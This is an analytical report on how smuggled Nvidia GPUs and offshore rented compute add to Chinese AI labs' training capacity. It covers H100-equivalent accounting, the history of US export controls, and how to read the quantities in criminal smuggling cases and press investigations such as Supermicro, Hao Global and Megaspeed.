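# Smuggled GPUs and offshore compute rental as hidden inputs to Chinese AI training

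## What hidden compute is and how it is counted

Chinese AI companies train their models partly on hidden compute, which consists of chips smuggled into China against US export controls and chips the companies rent in data centers abroad. These chips do not appear in official sales figures. China's visible compute consists of the chips it bought lawfully from foreign makers or produced at home. When a Chinese lab releases a model that seems too good for its known chips, observers sometimes take this as a sign of stolen technology, but that inference fails if the lab had more compute than was known.

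The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that labs use to train large AI models. During training, the GPUs process a mass of text, measure the errors in the model's predictions, and repeatedly make small adjustments to the enormous set of numbers that makes up the model. Each step consists of multiplication and addition. One GPU would take far too long, so a lab splits the work among thousands of them in a training cluster, where fast links let them exchange results. The GPUs must stay synchronized. If updates arrive late, training can become unstable or fail, according to *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

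Training compute matters because larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, and increasing either model size or data increases the number of operations a run needs. The number of operations a lab can perform is its number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed actually used (the utilization), times the duration of the run. At equal utilization, 10,000 GPUs do the same work in two months as 5,000 do in four. A lab with few chips can therefore match a rival's single run by taking longer, but it cannot do this for all its work at once. Besides the final training run, which produces the released model, it needs GPUs for experiments, failed runs, later reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), and inference (running the finished model for users).

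### Adding up different chips

China's stock includes many kinds of chip that differ widely in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 GPU. To convert a chip, they divide its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication instead of skipping the zeros, and "8-bit" refers to a low-precision number format that AI models tolerate well. A fleet's size in H100e is the sum of this ratio over all its chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, uses this definition, as does Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk.

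On this scale, an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, is about 0.32 H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits on sales to China, is about 0.15, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is about 2.5. These differences make raw chip counts misleading. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only about 224,000 H100e. A smuggler who brings in 10,000 B200s adds 25,000 H100e, as much as a lawful purchase of roughly 167,000 H20s. If a news report gives the number of smuggled GPUs but not the model, and they could be anything from A100s to B200s, their total compute is uncertain by a factor of nearly eight.

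H100e measures only arithmetic performance, and Zakaria accepts it only for lack of a better measure. The H20 shows most clearly what it leaves out. To answer a user, a GPU fetches billions of stored values from memory and does very little arithmetic on each, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver those values. Nvidia gave the H20 weak arithmetic performance but unusually high memory bandwidth. Zakaria considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users, although it counts as less than a sixth of an H100.

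The measure also leaves out the links between chips, which large training runs depend on. By ChinaTalk's figures, the memory in a group of eight B200s delivers a combined 64 terabytes per second, while the network between the chips carries 14.4. A lab that substitutes many weak GPUs for a few strong ones has to send more of its traffic over that slower network, and at some point extra chips add nothing. The ChinaTalk article illustrates this with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including a core of 300,000 tightly connected frontier GPUs. The other has some 7 million chips, most of them old or built for inference. Only the first can train the next generation of frontier models. A count in 8-bit operations also leaves out the extra speed of Blackwell chips when they calculate in 4 bits, which is roughly double their 8-bit speed.

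Software and real-world performance are even harder to account for. Zakaria's figures imply that the Ascend 910C, the leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei, is worth about 0.77 H100e, five times as much as an H20. The other ChinaTalk article ranks the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. That ranking may be too harsh, and the article gives no measurements to support it. But independent tests of Huawei's hardware and software at scale are lacking, so the 0.77 figure reflects little more than the chip's specifications.

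These errors do not cancel out for hidden compute. Smuggled and rented GPUs are mostly Hopper and Blackwell models, which suit large training runs, while most of the visible stock is H20s and Huawei chips. Hidden compute therefore probably makes up a larger share of what a Chinese lab can use for training than of China's total H100e. Other factors have the opposite effect. Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Zakaria's count also does not subtract chips that have burned out.

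### Four sources and three senses of "hidden"

Zakaria sorts China's compute by how companies obtain it. Legal imports come from Nvidia and, in much smaller numbers, AMD. Both publish accounts, so outsiders can estimate these imports with some confidence. Domestic chips come mainly from Huawei, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and several smaller makers. Company reports give a fair idea of how many domestic chips there are but a poor idea of how well they work. Smuggled chips are Nvidia GPUs that entered the country in breach of US controls. Chips rented abroad are in data centers outside China, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use them remotely. Zakaria calls his estimate of this rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties".

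Compute from these sources can be hidden in quite different ways. Smuggling chips into China breaks US export law, and those who take part conceal it, so what outsiders know comes from prosecutors and journalists. But reselling the chips inside China is legal there, as Epoch AI points out, so reporters have been able to find sellers who advertise.

Renting abroad, by contrast, was generally lawful in early 2026, subject to checks on end use and sanctions. But in November 2026 the US announced a rule that requires licenses for chip exports to five countries, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Rented compute is hidden only in the sense that the lab does not publish it, though the provider may not disclose it either. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would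 say.

A total can also omit compute that nobody has concealed, because the analyst was counting something else. In its series on who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI credits each chip to its owner, lists smuggled chips separately from China's official purchases, and does not measure cloud rental. If ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents GPUs from the American company Oracle, they count as Oracle's. This is a sound way to measure ownership, but a reader who takes the official China series for all the compute a Chinese lab can use will be surprised by how good the lab's models are.

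### The export rules and what they left open

Chinese demand for smuggled and rented GPUs comes from the gap between what labs want and what they can lawfully buy. That gap has widened and narrowed several times.

| Period | Strongest Nvidia AI chip lawfully on sale to China | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 0.32 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 1.0 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 |
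| April to July 2025 | None: the H20 needed a license, and Washington issued none | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, under license | 0.15 |
| From January 2026 | H200, under license; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November | about 1.0 |

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips as a class, based on their arithmetic performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year that followed. Under the first round of controls, they could therefore still legally buy the H800, which was about three times as fast in plain arithmetic as the A100 they had been buying.

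The department closed this loophole in October 2023 with a much stricter limit on computing performance. US rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia then released the H20, with its performance reduced to meet the limit. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the next restriction, according to Epoch AI, and used them for inference. Chinese labs now had to turn to smugglers or data centers abroad for H100-class GPUs, which large training runs need. Zakaria assumes that significant smuggling began in 2024, after the legal supply of these chips had ended.

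In April 2025 the Commerce Department also required a license for the H20, which effectively stopped its sale. The US government reversed that decision in July and began to issue licenses, but this had little effect at first. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia booked no H20 sales to China in that quarter, and that a plan for the US government to take 15% of the proceeds had not yet been put into regulation. China then restricted H20 imports. This made the Chinese government partly responsible for any shortage of lawful Nvidia chips in the country, and meant that looser US rules would no longer guarantee that chips arrived.

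The H200 has the same computing performance as the H100 but better memory. The US had barred it from China until President Trump, after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, said he would allow sales to approved customers. In January 2026 the US began to review applications case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, and Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The evidence on quantity caps is thinner. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

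If all ten buyers had that allowance, the American ceiling would be about a million chips, but Beijing's was far lower. Chinese officials told companies in the summer that they could buy limited quantities for training and should prefer Chinese processors for inference, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to press reports that Reuters summarized in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Deliveries were slow. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress of "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November several large internet companies had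 about 10,000 H200s each, and Reuters' sources said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to October 25. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. By early December, Nvidia had not announced that shipments would resume.

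Her $2.4 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips. It would work out to $4,000 per chip, about a tenth of what an H200 in a server cost on China's unofficial market a year earlier. Either most of the stockpile does not appear in those sales, or the count is too high. In either case, an estimate of China's usable compute should exclude the warehoused chips until they are installed and can be used for training.

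Lawful supply in December 2026 consists mostly of Chinese chips and weaker Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. Buyers still want stronger chips, and some H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to Reuters' sources. Any that carried a US license evaded only Beijing's limits, and older smuggling estimates do not cover hidden imports of this kind. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for one with Blackwell chips.

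## Reading the criminal cases for chips that reached China

At such prices smuggling is profitable, and since 2025 prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged more than two dozen people with offenses connected to it. Their filings are the firmest public evidence of how many chips reached China, but they are easy to misread. Conspiring to break the export rules is a crime even if no chip moves, so the largest number in a case often describes what the defendants tried to buy.

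Anyone who wants a quantity from a case should ask five questions:

- Is the number an allegation, an admission or a finding? A US case usually begins with a complaint, which is an investigator's sworn account, or with an indictment, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. In a guilty plea the defendant admits the offense, often along with a set of facts agreed with the prosecutors. A conviction at trial means that the jury found the offense proved, but not necessarily every dollar figure in the charges.
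- Did the defendants order the chips, ship them, or get them into China? Press releases often merge the three into one sum.
- Did the authorities seize any? Seized chips tend to stay in the headline figure.
- Which models were they, and how many? Prosecutors often give only a sum of money or a number of servers.
- Who was the final user? A chip in a ministry or a university adds to China's compute, but it does not train a company's model.

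### How the chips travel

The schemes range from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands, but most work in much the same way. A front company poses as an ordinary customer. Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Hao Global of Houston was a shell company. The front usually buys from a server maker or a distributor, not from Nvidia. When the seller asks who will use the machines, the front names a false end user, sometimes in a signed certificate. The money comes from China through intermediaries. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through firms in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, The Wire China reported, citing court documents.

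The goods then go to a country that needs no license, or needed none at the time. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that in a Los Angeles case the papers listed Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid when the shipments left. Brokers repackage or relabel the servers, describe them as ordinary computer parts and send them on to Hong Kong or the mainland. Taiwan was a stop in the largest case. The US license rule of November 2026 covers Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the transit countries that come up most often, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, but it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States.

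The figures become less reliable toward the end of this route. American investigators can get invoices from the server maker, transfer records from banks and customs declarations from freight companies, so the amount ordered is often exact. They have no such access to a data center in Shenzhen, so the amount received has to be established from messages, admissions or inference. They also don't need that access to prove the offense, which is exporting the goods without a license, regardless of who uses them afterward.

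### Converting dollars and servers into chips

Many filings give no chip count, so readers have to estimate one from prices. Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight H100s. That is $180,000 per board, or $22,500 per chip if every board was full. Complete servers cost more because they also contain CPUs, memory and power supplies. Greg Lui, a California reseller whom federal agents arrested in October 2026, ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. That is about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per GPU if each server held eight, as AI training servers commonly do.

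At these prices, $1 million spent by the front company buys between 28 and 44 chips. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same sum buys fewer chips at the Chinese end of the trade. The chip model matters even more than the price, since a B200 counts for nearly eight times as much as an A100.

### Supermicro: $2.5 billion bought, $510 million traced to China

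The largest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. They did not charge the company.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Prosecutors say a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion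 worth of servers through the alleged scheme in 2024 and 2025.

The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say how much reached China only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least about $510 million worth of servers went there. Press reports have mostly treated the larger sum as the amount smuggled. Fortune (2026), for instance, wrote that prosecutors had charged Liaw with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of GPUs to China.

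The $510 million figure is a minimum because it covers only about three weeks of a scheme that lasted into a second year. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also makes clear that it includes only servers assembled in the United States. Spending was unusually fast in those weeks. At that rate, Company-1 would have spent its entire $2.5 billion in about 15 weeks. Those weeks came just after Washington stopped sales of the H20 and, by Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, just as B200s entered the scheme.

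For the remaining $2 billion, prosecutors offer a description without an amount. They allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered went to China through brokers. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. It estimates that the full purchase contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or roughly 141,000 H100e. At the same mix of chips, the possible readings are far apart:

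| Reading of the indictment | Value of servers in China | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount stated outright | $510 million | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| "Most", taken as half | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Everything Company-1 bought | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |

The last two columns depend on Epoch AI's assumed mix, because the public figures do not break the servers down by model. If the spring shipments contained a larger share of B200s than the other shipments, the $510 million bought more compute than the table shows.

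One piece of physical evidence supports the lowest reading. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummies, non-working copies of servers that were already in China. If all 2,107 were dummies and each stood for a machine with eight GPUs, about 16,900 chips had gone to China, close to the 16,000 that $510 million would have bought. The first figure comes from a server count and the second from a dollar amount, but both may cover the same machines, so they should not be added together. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's release spoke of only "hundreds of servers", which matches neither estimate.

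The dummies also show how an inspection can falsely reassure. Before a Commerce Department visit in December 2025, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number labels with a hair dryer and sticking them onto dummies. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. An auditor's sighting of a server in Malaysia or Thailand is therefore weaker evidence against smuggling than it sounds.

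Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The four counts include the three conspiracies in the March indictment: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, accurately described it as a plea in a $2.5 billion scheme. The plea does not necessarily mean that Sun admitted to that figure, because someone can admit to joining a conspiracy without agreeing on how much it moved. Freifeld does not report how many servers Sun admitted sending to China.

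Better numbers may still come out. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes, and a judge is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

### Hao Global: 7,000 chips sought, 1,776 believed delivered

The Hao Global case is much smaller, but it includes an admission of guilt and an account of individual shipments. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House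 moves to send AI chips to China* put the number at more than 7,000 GPUs, also including attempted exports. But the same article elsewhere described the $160 million as the value of chips the company had sold to Chinese businesses, which would count every attempted export as a delivery.

The Wire China traced each purchase. Hsu bought the first 60 baseboards, with up to 480 H100s, from the computer maker Lenovo in October 2024. He told its compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina in November, and they were flown from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong with little trouble. Lenovo called the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork.

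The next order, worth $55.6 million, was for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time the buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, and the supposed user was an AI company in Thailand. Commerce Department agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The group then turned to warehouses around New York City, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the name of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five shipments that had passed through these warehouses. The smugglers declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, and the goods probably went on to China.

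In May 2025, acting on a tip, agents secretly removed the GPUs from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom to an undercover agent. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks to collect the GPUs, agents detained the GPUs again. The Justice Department says agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash across the whole operation.

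Some shipments failed or were intercepted, so only about a quarter of the headline 7,000 chips are believed to have reached China. Epoch AI takes the figure, 1,776, from the plea agreement. At most 480 of these came from the October 2024 boards, so most must have come from other purchases. The figure covers only Hsu, not everyone who used the warehouses. Investigators also found two cases in which the chips came from a different vendor, in Massachusetts.

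Hsu was due for sentencing on February 18, 2026, and faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company. They say Gong ran the relabeling and Yuan organized the inspection of the goods before the ransom. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that both had pleaded not guilty and would face a jury in Houston.

### Small deliveries and orders that failed

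Prosecutors separated completed exports from failed ones in the Janford Realtor indictment of November 2025, which makes it unusually easy to interpret. They allege that four defendants sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and another of 50 H200s. The delivered A100s were the oldest and weakest chips in the case, and total about 126 H100e.

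The defendants had received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme, and the government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

A criminal case can involve a much larger sum even though no chips shipped. In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. English placed the order in October 2023 in the name of a company in Thailand and paid more than $20 million toward it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The server company noticed that Zheng's business was in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the emails. The chip maker could not verify the end user either, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English tried to order 500 more servers for another Thai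 company, which also failed. The two failed orders covered 1,100 servers with controlled chips, perhaps 8,800 GPUs.

In 2025 US authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who faced charges under the Export Control Reform Act, according to PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions*. Epoch AI lists about 1,600 H100s for their company, ALX Solutions.

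### Greg Lui: $300 million alleged, 27 servers described

Authorities arrested Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, on October 1, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) gives the whole sum as the value of servers smuggled to China, so it covers alleged completed exports, not just orders. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others routed the servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

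The details that Kovar reports from the indictment support parts of that total. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, a little over half of the total. Lui sent 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China. This is evidence that the servers reached China, but it is one participant's word, and they were worth only $7.6 million.

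If the other servers cost as much as these 27, $300 million would have bought about 1,070 servers, with about 8,500 GPUs. The price suggests the GPUs were H100s, because it would cover a full baseboard at the price Hao Global paid, plus the rest of the server. The Justice Department has not named the model or the manufacturer.

Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. Prosecutors also took more than two years to bring charges over the Georgia orders. The court record so far is therefore bound to contain few cases about smuggling in 2026, however much took place.

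### Singapore and Taiwan

In Singapore's 2025 fraud case, the alleged lie was about who would use the servers. Prosecutors can prove that someone deceived a seller without proving where the servers ended up. Epoch AI has two entries for the case: Li Ming, with about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million, and Aperia, with about 10,000 worth $250 million. Both work out to exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI appears to have calculated the counts by dividing dollar amounts by an assumed price. The counts should therefore carry less weight than the 1,776 chips in Hsu's plea agreement.

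In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers smuggled, but the article describes questionable purchases of servers that "may contain" Nvidia chips. At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold about 7,300 GPUs, but these can't be reliably added to a count of chips in China until prosecutors establish the model and the destination. The same article covers a Malaysian investigation into a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company. Press reports say Megaspeed has missing inventory, but this has not yet led to a criminal charge.

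Taiwan's indictment is clearer about how many servers reached China. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on August 24, 2026, and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, entered China. At eight chips per server, that is 592 GPUs. If a B300 counts the same as a B200, these GPUs provide about 1,500 H100e, nearly as much computing power as all the chips in Hsu's plea agreement and twelve times as much as Janford's 400 A100s.

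### Alleged, admitted and proven quantities

The table gives each case at its latest reported stage, though some of the older ones have probably progressed further. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions by December 2026. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but gave details only of Sun's plea. None of the quantities below is based on a trial verdict.

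| Case | Largest quantity alleged | Quantity specifically traced to China | Quantity admitted | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought | At least $510 million of servers | None reported | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Hao Global | $160 million, over 7,000 GPUs, including attempts | 1,776 GPUs | 1,776 GPUs, as "believed" delivered | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
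| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and ten machines with H100s | 400 A100s | None reported | Charges, November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,100 servers with controlled chips | None | None reported | Charges, March 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | No separate figure | None reported | Charges, 2025 |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million of servers | 27 servers | None reported | Arrest, October 2026 |
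| Singapore fraud case | About 15,600 H100s, converted from $390 million | No separate figure | None reported | Charges, 2025 |
| Singapore, 917 servers | 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips | No separate figure | None reported | Charges, November 2026 |
| Taiwan | 130 servers with B300s | 74 servers | None reported | Indictment, August 2026 |

The choice of column changes the total about sixfold. The quantities specifically traced to China add up to roughly 32,000 H100e, about 29,000 of which come from the $510 million of Supermicro servers. The largest quantities alleged add up to about 190,000, assuming servers of unknown type held eight H100s each. That larger total includes seized chips and orders that never shipped, so it overstates what these defendants delivered. The smaller total is very likely too low. If half of Company-1's purchases reached China, the minimum implied by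 the word "most", the traced total rises to about 74,000. How one reads that word affects the total more than anything else in the table. Neither total includes smuggling that prosecutors have not found.

### Who used the chips

In the published accounts of these cases, prosecutors do not name any AI lab as the final user. Supermicro's servers went to unnamed "customers" in China. Hao Global's buyers were an unnamed company in Shenzhen and a logistics firm in Hong Kong, which is unlikely to have wanted 2,400 GPUs for its own use. The Justice Department also alleges that Gong and Yuan conspired with employees of an AI technology company in China, but it does not name the company or say that it trained models.

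Yuan's company is a subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, a data center provider whose clients include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to The Wire China. That client list does not show that any of the four received these chips, and none of them is a defendant.

Some of the chips may not have gone to AI labs. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, while the indictment, as Kovar describes it, refers to a buyer based in China. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of Hao Global's were unlikely to supply frontier training clusters, but that the chips might go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes that the chips would go to military users, saying China has more than enough domestic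 chips for that purpose.

Prosecutors probably know more than they have published. The Supermicro defendants exchanged encrypted messages about where in China the servers should go, and those addresses could come out at Liaw's trial. Until then, the court record can support a national total of smuggled chips, but linking any of them to a particular lab requires other evidence.

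## Weighing press reports and missing inventory

Journalists uncovered most of the publicly known smuggling, and it has never reached a court. They cannot demand bank records or search a warehouse, but they can call a dealer in Shenzhen, ask for a price and look at the stock, which American investigators cannot easily do. Press reports are therefore most useful for the Chinese end of the trade, where court filings are vaguest. Their reliability depends on what the reporters saw.

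| What the reporters had | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sales contracts and company documents | The model, price and quantity that the parties agreed on | Whether the seller delivered, and whether the same chips appear in another dealer's contract |
| Photographs of chips or servers | The seller probably had that model | The quantity, date and place; sellers can reuse pictures |
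| Customs records | How many units entered a country, and their value | Where the goods went next |
| A dealer's own account | Usual prices and order sizes | Whether the dealer exaggerated to win business |
| Unnamed officials or insiders | Events with no public paper trail, such as a halted investigation | Almost everything a reader would need to check the claim |

Articles that draw on the same evidence count as one report. For example, in December 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with missing inventory, and other outlets, including some in Bangkok and in the cryptocurrency press, retold it.

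### The resale market in China

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of smuggled GPUs on online marketplaces in China and contacted 25 of them. Many sellers dealt in dozens of chips a month. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. According to Epoch AI's summary of the two articles, one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

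The two counts probably cover many of the same shops, so they should not be added. They are better evidence of how open the market was than of how much it sold. The reporters reached about a third of the sellers in the first count and a ninth in the second. The rest had only advertised, and an online shop may hold no stock and pass orders to a wholesaler.

Epoch AI also lists five sellers whose deals reporters described in enough detail to count. They sold about 9,300 GPUs in total, and three brokers, known as Mike, William and Leslie Zhou, handled all but 66 of them. Their prices were around $50,000 per chip, compared with the roughly $35,000 per GPU that Greg Lui paid for complete servers in California. If the whole market is as concentrated as this small sample, missing one big broker would throw off an estimate more than missing fifty small shops.

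The Financial Times had the best evidence on sales. In July 2025 it reported that dealers in China had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* attributes the report to sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The newspaper also published pictures of boxed server racks with Supermicro and ASUS logos that sellers had advertised on Chinese social media. Both companies denied knowing how their products got there, and the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement.

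Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 GPUs, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, assuming 55% were B200s. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. With the same mix of chips, that would be about 9,600 GPUs, more than the five smaller sellers on Epoch AI's list handled combined.

The $1 billion in sales reported by the Financial Times may largely overlap with the Supermicro case, so adding it to the court total risks counting the same chips twice. Prosecutors traced at least $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025, inside the period the newspaper covered. At a resale markup of 1.5 to 2 times, those servers would have sold for between $765 million and about $1 billion. The newspaper also mentioned Dell and ASUS machines, so the overlap can't be complete, but Epoch AI couldn't determine its size.

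Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it services only authorized products. But *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the Senate Banking Committee, on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. The company no longer disputes that smuggling happens, but the amount remains uncertain.

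### Megaspeed: 136,000 GPUs imported, 86,000 catalogued

Megaspeed rents out GPUs in Malaysia and Indonesia. It began as a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which sold it five months after the first US chip controls. It changed hands again in November 2023 and became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner four days later, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). At the end of 2023 it had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much, without explaining who paid for it.

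Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to count at least 136,000 imported GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI values these at about $1.7 billion and, assuming that 80% were B200s, counts them as 111,000 H100e. That is about three and a half times the 32,000 H100e that prosecutors have specifically traced to China in all the criminal cases combined, so how one treats Megaspeed has a large effect on any national total.

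The gap is less exact than it looks. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a secondhand summary of the Bloomberg investigation. If that is right, and the 86,000 catalogued GPUs were counted on the same visits, about 80,000 of them were older models. But the customs records can account for fewer than 68,000 older models. Either Megaspeed had chips that the records missed, or the two inventories covered different sites or dates. More than 50,000 Blackwells could then be missing.

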